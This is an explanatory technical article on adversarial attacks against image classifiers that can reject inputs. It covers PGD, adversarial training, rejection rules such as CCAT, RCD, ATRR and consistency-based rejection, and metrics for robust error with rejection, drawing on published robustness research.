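# Adaptive attack ensembles for testing classifiers that can reject inputs

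## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and the option to reject

An image classifier takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "ship". Neural networks do this very well on ordinary images, but an attacker can often make a network return the wrong class by changing the image so slightly that a person sees no difference. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Some proposed defences let the classifier reject an input, which means returning no class. A classifier that can do this is called a selective classifier.

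Testing a selective classifier takes two searches for every image. The outer attack is a search for an altered image that the classifier accepts and gets wrong. The inner attack is a search for a very small change that makes the classifier reject an image it should have classified. Either search can fail to find what it is looking for even when it exists, so testers run several attacks of each kind and count the worst result for each image. The names come from *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023). Both searches build on older methods for classifiers that always answer.

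### Measuring a small change

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example for an image x as another image x′ that is a small distance from x and for which the classifier's answer differs from the true class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the underlying assumption that a small enough change does not alter the true class, so a different answer must be an error.

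Most of the work discussed here measures distance by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use.

A budget of 8/255 under ℓ∞ lets an attacker raise or lower each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. Computers usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The budget is then about 0.031, and a value that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), and the limit applies to each separately, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image at once. Shifting each by the full 8 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the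 ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, sets for images of this size. Robustness figures under the two distances are therefore not comparable.

Three sets of test images come up often. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. SVHN contains colour images of house-number digits from Google Street View at 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, also 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, including dogs, frogs, ships and trucks.

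The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The MNIST budget is large, about 76 brightness levels, but Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a digit under noise of that size, whereas a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess.

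Real attackers have no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this model of the attacker is highly limited. They defend it on the grounds that a classifier that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. However, a classifier that withstands these small changes may still fail under realistic ones.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

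For each class, a network computes a raw score called the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Suppose a network with three classes is given a photograph of a dog and computes logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21 (before rounding), so the probability of "dog" is 7.39/11.21, or 0.66. The table compares this result with those for two altered versions of the photograph. All the numbers in the example and the table are invented.

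| Image | Logits (dog, frog, ship) | Probabilities | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 | dog | 0.66 |
| Altered to look like a frog | 1.2, 1.9, 0.1 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | frog | 0.60 |
| Altered to lower confidence | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | dog | 0.37 |

The frog row shows that a confident prediction can be wrong. The last row matters only when the classifier can reject inputs. An ordinary classifier still labels that image correctly, but one that rejects every input with confidence below, say, 0.5 would reject it.

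### Projected gradient descent

Random noise is a poor way to look for adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Attackers instead use the network's gradients, which give the direction to move each pixel value.

For that they need a quantity that changes smoothly, called a loss, because "right or wrong" usually stays the same under a tiny change. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. It is 0.42 for the original dog and 1.21 for the version classified as a frog. The margin loss is the largest wrong logit minus the true one, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. In the same example, it goes from −1.0 to 0.7.

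Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard search. Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the budget: reset any value that has strayed more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value.
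5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, keeping the best image found.
6. Start again from another random point.

Each round computes x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + η · sign(∇L(x_t, y))), where L is the loss, y the true class, η the step size and Π the projection. The method is called projected gradient descent, although strictly it is gradient ascent because it increases the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used steps of 2 brightness levels and a budget of 8 in its CIFAR-10 experiments. A pixel originally at 100 that starts the search at 103 might go to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection resets to 108.

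An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, even this cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4% at a budget of 0.3.

The search is restarted from different points because a gradient carries only local information. Each run climbs towards a local maximum of the loss, and there may be a higher one elsewhere in the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the searches ended in many different places but at very similar loss values, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher values.

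### Aiming at a particular class

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns the specific wrong class the attacker chose. In theory the untargeted task is easier, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. In practice, an untargeted search can move in the wrong direction. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows how this happens using a toy classifier with a single numeric input and three classes.

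Suppose the true class is 0. Within the budget, the logit for class 1 never exceeds the logit for class 0, but the logit for class 2 does near the left end of the permitted range. The margin loss uses whichever wrong logit is larger at the current point. A search that starts in the left half therefore succeeds, while one that starts in the right half moves towards class 1, reaches the edge of the budget and fails. With two random starts, PGD finds the error 75% of the time.

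Gowal and colleagues' remedy is the multi-targeted attack, which runs a separate search for each wrong class, raising that class's logit relative to the true one, and succeeds if any search does. In the toy case, two searches always suffice. They then drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. On inputs where an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% of the time when just one wrong class was reachable. The multi-targeted attack found one every time. They prove that it always does so for linear models if the set of permitted inputs is convex and there is at least one search per wrong class. The proof does not extend to deep networks, and they could construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better, which is a reason to run both.

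The distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks matters more when a classifier can reject inputs. Carlini and colleagues observe that many untargeted attacks work by lowering confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise confidence in another. Lowering confidence is enough to fool a classifier that must answer, but a classifier that can reject doubtful inputs may reject the altered input. An attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted therefore has good reason to raise confidence in one wrong class as much as possible.

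### White-box access and adversarial training

The attacker needs the network's weights to compute gradients. White-box access means complete knowledge of the model, its parameters and its defence, including any rejection rule. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Evaluators normally assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. A defence that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands black-box attackers, because they know less about it.

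PGD also underlies the most successful defence. In adversarial training, developers attack the network throughout its training and teach it to classify the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ on the examples the attack finds. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture trained only on clean images reached 95.2% accuracy on them.

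That loss of clean accuracy is typical, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an account of its cause. The paper splits robust error (the share of inputs on which some permitted change produces a wrong answer) into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where its answer changes.

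Reducing natural error can sharply conflict with reducing robust error. For example, suppose inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width ε, and the true label flips from one strip to the next. A classifier that gets every label right has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, because every point is within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues derive from this trade-off, minimises a sum of two terms, with a parameter that sets the balance between them. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs, and the second penalises any difference between the output on a clean input and the output on the worst nearby input.

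Robustness has improved since then but is still limited. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 98 models that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their mean accuracy under attack is 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images, while the best model without adversarial training reaches 99.5% on clean images.

### What a failed attack shows

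All of these accuracies under attack are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, which is the share of images for which no adversarial example exists within the budget. Testers can measure only the share for which their attack found none, and a better attack can only lower that figure. When PGD fails on an image, the image may be safe, or PGD may have stopped at a local maximum of the loss and missed an adversarial example elsewhere within the budget.

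The measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell as the attack got stronger, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues used the multi-targeted attack to reduce accuracy to 44.03% on the model that Mądry's group had released for public attack. This later drop is small, so the conjecture about gradients has held up fairly well here. The drop was larger for TRADES, from the about 57% that Zhang and colleagues had reported to 53.07% under the multi-targeted attack.

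Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven appeared strong only because their gradients were useless for the attacker's search. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more, although the designers had tried to tailor their own tests to each defence. A defender has to rule out every attack, because a single successful method is enough to break the defence. Mathematical proofs can do this for particular inputs, but usually only for small budgets and for networks designed with the proof in mind.

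### Why let a classifier reject, and at what price

Chen and colleagues argue for rejection on the grounds that even the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack, and might be able to decline to answer on some of them instead. They add that adversarially trained models tend to perform badly against attacks unlike those used in training, and that in a safety-critical system, giving no answer is often much safer than giving a wrong one.

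But rejection has a downside. In their example, a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may be unable to respond, and a person may have to adjust the speed. The system has failed on a sign that it could have read correctly.

Earlier studies mostly did not penalise a defence for rejecting an altered input. A defence can score very well on a test that counts only accepted wrong answers, even if tiny changes make it reject most images. Chen and colleagues tested CCAT (confidence-calibrated adversarial training) on MNIST with a budget of 0.4. It rejected only 1.82% of clean images, and for 75.5% of the test images it classified the clean version correctly and their attacks found no altered version that it accepted and misclassified. But they could make it reject 99.3% of the test images by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, which is about five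 brightness levels out of 255 and a twentieth of the budget.

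## How classifiers decide to reject an input

The classifier's rejection rule determines whether it rejects an image changed by five brightness levels, and a white-box attacker designs the attack around that rule. Chen and colleagues compared five rules. Four use only the network's output for the image it receives. The fifth, their own, also runs a small attack on every incoming image and rejects the image if the prediction changes.

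### A threshold on confidence

The simplest rule rejects an input when the classifier's confidence is below a fixed threshold t. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give a general form of this rule, in which the classifier returns its prediction if M(x) ≥ t and otherwise answers "don't know". M(x) can be any score meant to measure how certain the classifier is about the input x. Using confidence as the score requires no retraining and almost no extra computation.

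An attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted must therefore raise the probability of some wrong class to at least t. To force a rejection, the attacker must bring the probability of every class below t. With t = 0.5 in the dog example, the classifier accepts the version altered to look like a frog because it gives the frog class a probability of 0.60.

Confidence thresholds do little to protect a network without adversarial training. Pang and colleagues attacked one with 10 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, and it classified 0.22% of the images correctly. With a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correctly classified images, accuracy on the accepted images was 0.18%. Under the same procedure, an adversarially trained network's accuracy rose from 53.58% to 57.23%. The attack did not take the threshold into account in either case.

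Pang and colleagues also argue that a classifier should reject the inputs it would misclassify, whether or not someone has altered them. The common aim is to reject every attacked image, but adversarially trained networks still classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT; Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) uses the same threshold rule but trains the network to give less confident predictions as an attack moves away from the original image. Standard adversarial training teaches the network to predict the true class with high confidence throughout the attack budget.

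Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. For the other half, PGD searches within the budget for the change δ that gives some wrong class the highest probability. The network then learns to output a mixture of the true label and a uniform distribution over the K classes:

target = λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.

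Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes λ fall very quickly. With ten classes, the target probability for the true class is 1 on a clean image, 0.41 at a tenth of the budget and 0.101 at half the budget, which is close to the 0.1 of a uniform guess.

On SVHN, CCAT's rejection threshold was about 0.6. The target for the true class falls below 0.6 once the alteration reaches roughly 6% of the training budget, which is less than half a brightness level. For an attacked MNIST image that differs from the original by 0.02, the target is 0.55. The trained network only approximates these targets, and they apply only to the altered images that PGD finds, but CCAT's tendency to reject slightly altered images still looks like a consequence of its design.

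### An extra class for rejection

A network can also learn rejection as one more class. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter introduced robust classification with detection (RCD) in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*. The network has K + 1 logits and rejects an input when the extra logit, here called a, is the largest, so there is no threshold to set. If the altered frog image has logits of 1.2 for dog, 1.9 for frog and 0.1 for ship, the network rejects it if a is 2.3 and outputs "frog" if a is 1.5.

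The defence holds on an image if, for every permitted change and every wrong class k, either the true class or the rejection class has a logit at least as large as that of k. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, give the training loss as a sum of three terms:

L = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_natural.

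L_natural is the cross-entropy on clean images, and L_robust is the highest cross-entropy within the budget, as in ordinary adversarial training. Only L_abstain rewards rejection. For each permitted change, it takes the smaller of two losses, one for not outputting the true class and one for not outputting the rejection class, and then takes the largest result over all changes. In the version Chen and colleagues used, each loss leaves the other acceptable class out of the softmax denominator, so the true class and the rejection class do not compete.

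Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained with interval bound propagation so that they could prove robustness. This method replaces the image with the full range of permitted pixel values and computes, layer by layer, a range certain to contain each logit. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report a provable robust error below 63.63%, with a natural error of 55.6%. Chen and colleagues, who did not need proofs, used PGD to find the worst cases in training, so the robustness figures for their RCD models come only from attacks.

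Baharlouei and colleagues extend the rule to several rejection classes and reject an input assigned to any of them. Adding classes alone did not help, because the network sent all the adversarial examples to a few of them. After adding a penalty that spreads the examples across the classes, they report that provable accuracy rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST over a single rejection class.

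### Rectified confidence

The probability a classifier assigns to the true class, which Pang and colleagues call the true confidence, would be far more useful than ordinary confidence for deciding whether to trust a prediction. They show that true confidence perfectly separates right from wrong predictions when ordinary confidence exceeds one half. True confidence equals ordinary confidence when the prediction is right, but is below one half when the prediction is wrong, because the predicted class already has more than half the probability. For the adversarially trained network above, thresholding on true confidence would have raised accuracy on accepted images under attack to 88.75%, compared with 57.23% for ordinary confidence.

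The true class is unknown when a classifier is in use, so the true confidence, which is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class, has to be estimated. In adversarial training with rectified rejection (ATRR), a small additional network that shares most of its layers with the classifier computes a score A(x) between 0 and 1. The rule rejects x when the rectified confidence, A(x) × confidence, is below a threshold. Training pushes this product towards the true confidence, so the ideal A(x) is the probability of the true class divided by that of the predicted class.

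For the unaltered dog image, the ideal score is 1 and the rectified confidence stays at 0.66. For the image classified as a frog, the ideal score is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5, which lowers the rectified confidence to 0.30. A threshold of 0.5 would now reject the frog image.

Pang and colleagues prove that a good approximation of A(x) is enough to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. If A(x) is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the classifier accepts only inputs with confidence above 1/(2 − ξ), rectified confidence is above one half for every correct prediction and below one half for every wrong one. With ξ = 0.1, the required confidence is about 0.53.

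The proof does not apply to inputs where A(x) is inaccurate, and an attacker can search for those. It also covers only confident predictions, which were about half of the predictions on attacked images in one of Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. In their main comparisons, they dropped the separate confidence condition and used rectified confidence alone. Chen and colleagues also tested the rule in that form.

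### Consistent prediction-based rejection

If an adversarial example lies just inside a wrong class, a small further change will usually change the prediction again. Consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), the method of Chen and colleagues, uses this to detect such examples. It aims to reject any input for which the prediction of an ordinary classifier, the base model, changes within a small distance called the consistency radius. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) and *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proposed this kind of check earlier. Chen and colleagues turned it into a working defence and designed attacks against it.

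For an input x, which may already contain an attacker's changes, the procedure is:

1. Run the base model on x and record the predicted class ŷ.
2. Set x₀ = x.
3. Take m PGD steps away from that prediction, x_i = Π(x_{i−1} + η · sign(∇L(x_{i−1}, ŷ))), where L is the cross-entropy loss and Π keeps the result within the consistency radius of x.
4. Call the last image T(x) and run the base model on it.
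5. Return ŷ if the prediction for T(x) is also ŷ. Otherwise reject x.

The steps move away from the predicted class because the true class is unknown when the classifier is in use. They start from x itself rather than a random point, so the same input always gives the same T(x), and an attacker with white-box access can compute it exactly.

| Dataset | Consistency radius | Radius in brightness levels | Radius as a share of the training budget | Steps m | Step size η |
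|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 25.5 | 33% | 20 | 0.01 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.0055 | 1.4 | 18% | 10 | 0.001 |

This makes CPR much slower than the other rules. Each input needs m forward and m backward passes, plus two forward passes for the predictions on x and T(x). The total is 22 forward and 20 backward passes on MNIST, and 12 forward and 10 backward on each of the other two datasets. An ordinary classifier needs one forward pass.

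CPR does not change how the base model is trained. Chen and colleagues built it on networks trained with either standard adversarial training or TRADES. A base model without such training would be a poor choice because many clean images would lie too close to a class boundary to pass the check.

### Setting the rejection rate

A stricter threshold stops more wrong answers but also rejects more ordinary images. Researchers therefore first decide what share of good inputs they are willing to reject. They then take held-out clean images, keep those that the network classifies correctly, and set the threshold so that the chosen share falls below it. Stutz and colleagues allow at most 1%, and found that allowing 2% or 5% improved robustness only slightly. Since this uses only clean images, the threshold does not depend on which attack the tester runs later.

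Chen and colleagues allow 1% on MNIST and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10, using the last 1,000 test images. CPR has no score to threshold, so they enlarge the consistency radius until the rejection rate reaches about the same level. The actual rejection rates on all clean test images were higher for every rule except RCD:

| Rule | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold, adversarial training | 1.79% | 8.91% | 13.00% |
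| CCAT | 1.82% | 7.73% | 9.12% |
| RCD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.07% |
| ATRR | 2.51% | 8.98% | 12.09% |
| CPR, adversarial training | 1.99% | 7.34% | 9.57% |

Most of the rejections beyond the 1% and 5% limits are harmless, because those limits apply only to correctly classified images and a good rule also rejects many misclassified ones. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network correctly classifies 84.84% of clean images when it cannot reject any. With the confidence threshold, it rejects 13.00% and correctly classifies 90.55% of the rest. The threshold therefore rejects about 46% of the images the network would misclassify and 7% of those it would classify correctly. The same calculation for CPR gives about 35% and 5%.

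The confidence threshold exceeded its 5% limit, and the two rules had slightly different rejection rates. The gap is much wider for RCD, which rejected no clean images on two of the datasets.

### What an exact consistency check would guarantee

If CPR's check were exact, the classifier would reject an input whenever the base model's prediction changed anywhere within a radius r of it. An attacker's success against the selective classifier would then depend on the base model in a simple way, which we can call the shift rule.

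The classifier accepts an altered image x″ only if the base model gives the same class to every point within r of x″. If that class is wrong and x″ is within ε of the clean image x, the base model is also wrong at the point a distance r from x″ on the straight line towards x. That point is at most ε − r from x. (If x″ is closer to x than r, the base model is wrong on x itself.) The classifier can therefore accept a wrong answer within ε of x only if the base model is already wrong somewhere within ε − r of x.

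If the classifier rejects an altered image x′ at distance d from x, some point within r of x′ has a different prediction from x′. Both points are within d + r of x, and at least one of them must have a different prediction from x. So there is a class boundary within d + r of x.

The converse of this second part also holds. If the base model's prediction changes within d + r of x, some point within d of x is close enough to the change that an exact check rejects it. The attacker can then always force a rejection at distance d.

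With the MNIST radius of 0.1, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 could get a wrong answer accepted only if the base model were wrong somewhere within 0.2 of the original input. But to force a rejection with a change of 0.03, the attacker would need only a class boundary within 0.13 of that input. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with a budget of 8 brightness levels could get a wrong answer accepted only if the base model were wrong within 6.6 levels of the original input.

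Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues puts the two parts together. Write the radius as r = δε, with δ between 0 and 1. Count an input as lost if the attacker can either force a rejection within αε or get a wrong answer accepted within ε. The share of inputs lost is then no larger than the base model's robust error, without rejection, at the budget

ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

They state the theorem for two classes, although the argument above works for any number. They also show that the bound is tight, because for every α there are simple data distributions and base models for which no selective classifier can do better.

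In one example, the base model makes no errors on clean data and every clean input is at least 3ε/4 from a class boundary. With δ = 1/4, the selective classifier correctly classifies every input changed by up to ε/2, and it either rejects or correctly classifies inputs changed by more. The base model alone would fail under attack on every input between 3ε/4 and ε from a boundary.

A larger radius protects better against accepted wrong answers but worse against forced rejections. Once α reaches 1 − δ, the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement on the base model. The two terms in ε′ are equal when δ = (1 − α)/2. If rejection counts as an error only on clean inputs (α = 0), the best radius by this bound and the resulting ε′ are both half the budget. Tramèr had already proved this case.

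Chen and colleagues chose radii well below half the budget because larger radii lower clean accuracy. Tramèr points out that an exact check reduces accuracy on clean inputs to the base model's robust accuracy at the radius of the check. For CIFAR-10 and a radius of 4/255, he put the best robust accuracy then available without extra training data at about 79%. A selective classifier built on that model would have rejected or misclassified about a fifth of all clean images.

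### What the PGD check can miss

Finding every change of prediction near an input is intractable for a deep network, so CPR only approximates the exact check. CPR rejects an input only when T(x), a nearby point, has a different prediction, so the exact check would reject that input too. But CPR may accept an input that the exact check would reject, because m steps of PGD can miss a nearby point with a different prediction.

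This means only half of the shift rule holds for CPR as implemented. A rejection at distance d still requires a class boundary within d + r. But an accepted wrong answer at distance ε no longer requires the base model to be wrong at ε − r, because the attacker can look for an input where the PGD check fails. Theorem 1 therefore does not bound the number of inputs on which CPR can fail.

Chen and colleagues found that more steps improve robustness at α = 0, but with diminishing gains. The diminishing gains are weak evidence that the check is nearly exact, because extra steps from the same starting point may keep missing the same nearby changes.

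A check based on mathematical proof errs in the opposite direction. It accepts an input only if it can prove that the prediction stays the same throughout the radius, so the limit on accepted wrong answers holds. But such proofs can fail even when the prediction is stable, and Tramèr notes that a classifier relying on them may reject more inputs than one using an exact check.

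## Measuring failure when rejection has a cost

A stricter consistency check lets fewer wrong answers through but rejects more inputs that the base model would have classified correctly. Whether that makes the classifier better or worse depends on how harmful a rejection is. Most studies have assumed either that a rejection is as bad as a wrong answer or that rejecting an altered input does no harm. Chen and colleagues define a measure that includes both extremes as special cases and allows anything in between.

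### The two extremes

Let f(x) be the classifier's output for an input x, y the true class and ⊥ a rejection. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The standard robust error is

R_ε(f) = average over inputs of [ max over x′ within ε of x of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ].

This is the robust error introduced earlier, with a rejection counted as a wrong answer even at the very edge of the budget.

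Robust error with detection, as Tramèr defines it, is far more lenient:

R^rej_ε(f) = average over inputs of [ 1{f(x) ≠ y} or max over x′ within ε of x of 1{f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥} ].

Here "or" gives 1 if either part is 1. The classifier must get the clean input right and must not give a wrong answer on any altered input within the budget, though it may reject altered inputs. Rejecting a clean input is still an error, so a defence that rejects everything fails on every input.

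*Playing it Safe* uses the same two kinds of failure but adds them up as natural error + λ × adversarial error, where the developer chooses λ. The paper defends assigning no cost to rejection with cases in which rejecting an input is safer than giving a wrong answer. A medical system that suspects an attack can ask for further tests, and a self-driving car can come to a controlled stop. These cases show that a rejection costs less than a wrong answer, but not that it costs nothing.

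If rejection carries no penalty, even a useless classifier can look perfect. A classifier that memorises the clean test images and their labels, and rejects everything else, has a robust error with detection of zero but a standard robust error of 100%.

Learning theory still uses free rejection. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, study a learner that receives T examples one at a time. Some come from a fixed distribution and an adversary inserts the rest, but the learner doesn't know which are which. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but an abstention counts only on examples from the distribution. They prove that if the learner does not know the distribution, an adversary can force an expected number of errors of order √T, even for a very simple class of rules. Earlier work had shown that a learner that knows the distribution can keep the number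 to order log T. Not counting abstentions on inserted examples is easier to justify here than in image tests, because an inserted example need not be a slightly altered version of anything the learner should have recognised.

### Counting rejections close to the input

Chen and colleagues join the two measures with a parameter α between 0 and 1. The robust error with rejection at α is

R^rej_ε(f, α) = average over inputs of [ max over x′ within αε of x of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} or max over x″ within ε of x of 1{f(x″) is neither y nor ⊥} ].

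When an image is changed by at most αε, the classifier must return the true class. For larger changes, up to ε, it may return the true class or reject. For example, if ε is 8 brightness levels and α = 0.25, the classifier must correctly classify every version of an image changed by up to 2 levels, but it may reject versions changed by more than 2 and up to 8.

When α is 1, the first part covers the whole budget. The second part then adds nothing, because an accepted wrong answer is already an output other than y, so the formula gives the standard robust error. When α is 0, the first part covers only the clean input, and the formula gives robust error with detection. If a classifier never rejects, every output other than y is an accepted wrong answer, so the formula gives the standard robust error for any α.

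For a selective classifier, the error never falls as α grows, because the attacker has more room to force a rejection. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of error against α, since a tester may not know how harmful a rejection will be in use. The same group published an earlier version of the idea in a 2021 workshop paper, *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers With a Reject Option*.

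The two parts of the definition overlap, because an accepted wrong answer very close to the input satisfies both. Proposition 1 of Chen and colleagues removes the overlap:

1. If f(x′) ≠ y, the classifier has either rejected x′ or accepted it and returned a wrong class.
2. The first part is therefore 1 exactly when some point within αε is rejected, or is accepted and misclassified.
3. Since α is at most 1, any accepted wrong answer within αε also lies within ε, where the second part already counts it.
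4. Dropping the duplicate leaves

R^rej_ε(f, α) = average over inputs of [ max over x′ within αε of x of 1{f(x′) = ⊥} or max over x″ within ε of x of 1{f(x″) is neither y nor ⊥} ].

The test needs both an inner attack, within αε, and an outer attack, within ε, because no single altered image can be both rejected and accepted. An input counts as robust only if both attacks fail.

### Giving each rejection a price

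At any fixed α, a rejection either counts in full or not at all. A rejection loss is more flexible. It is a function ℓ(r) that gives the cost, from 0 to 1, of rejecting an input altered by a distance r. Chen and colleagues concentrate on losses that never increase with r, and use two kinds:

- The step loss is 1 if r ≤ α₀ε and 0 otherwise, for a chosen α₀ between 0 and 1.
- The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)^t, which falls gradually from 1 on a clean input to 0 at the edge of the budget. A larger t makes it fall faster at first.

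With a budget of 8 brightness levels, the costs are:

| Change to the image | Step, α₀ = 0.25 | Ramp, t = 1 | Ramp, t = 2 | Ramp, t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 level | 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 2 levels | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 4 levels | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 8 levels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues set α₀ to 0, 0.05 and 0.1 in their experiments. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the largest of these covers changes of up to about 7.7 brightness levels. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, it covers changes of only up to 0.8 of a level, which an ordinary image file cannot hold because it stores whole levels. On those two datasets, the step losses therefore penalise a rejection only if the image is clean or has been altered too slightly to save in such a file.

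The total robust loss combines the price of rejection with the price of a wrong answer:

L_ε(f; ℓ) = average over inputs of [ max over x′ within ε of x of cost(x′) ],

where cost(x′) is 1 if the classifier accepts x′ and gets it wrong, ℓ(r) if it rejects x′ at distance r from x, and 0 if it returns the true class. The attacker picks whichever altered input does the most damage.

Computing this separately for every possible rejection loss would be laborious. Lemma 1 of Chen and colleagues avoids that by computing it from the error curve. Write s(α) for the robust error with rejection at α. If ℓ never increases, is differentiable almost everywhere, and goes from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = ε, then

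L_ε(f; ℓ) = −∫₀¹ s(α) dℓ(αε).

The total robust loss is a weighted average of the curve, with each stretch of α weighted by how much the rejection loss falls over it. Chen and colleagues derive this from a more general lemma, but one can also see it by considering one input at a time.

Suppose first that the attacker can get a wrong answer accepted within the budget. The input's loss is then 1. On the curve, the input counts as an error at every α, and the weights add up to 1, so its weighted total is also 1.

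Now suppose the attacker can only force a rejection, and the closest rejected version lies at distance aε. That version is the attacker's best choice because the loss from a rejection does not increase with distance, so the loss is ℓ(aε). On the curve, the input counts as an error for every α ≥ a. The weights from a to 1 add up to ℓ(aε) − ℓ(ε), which equals ℓ(aε) because ℓ(ε) = 0. An input on which the attacker can do neither adds nothing to either side, and averaging over all inputs gives the lemma.

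The step loss falls only at α₀, so the total robust loss is s(α₀). For the ramp loss, the total robust loss is t ∫₀¹ s(α)(1 − α)^(t−1) dα. When t = 1, the ramp is linear and this integral is the area under the error curve.

Testers measure the curve at only a few points. Chen and colleagues used ten values of α and connected them with straight lines. Eight of the ten were 0.3 or below, and none were between 0.5 and 1. The range from 0.5 to 1 carries half of the weight with the linear ramp, a quarter with t = 2 and about 6% with t = 4. The estimate is therefore least certain for rejection losses that fall slowly.

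### A worked example

Suppose a base model correctly classifies five clean inputs, which lie 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12 units from a straight class boundary. The attacker's budget is 8 units and the consistency radius is 2. If the consistency check is exact, the shift rule from the previous section gives the result for each input. The attacker can get a wrong answer accepted if the clean input is within 8 − 2 = 6 units of the boundary, and can force a rejection by moving the input to within 2 units of the boundary.

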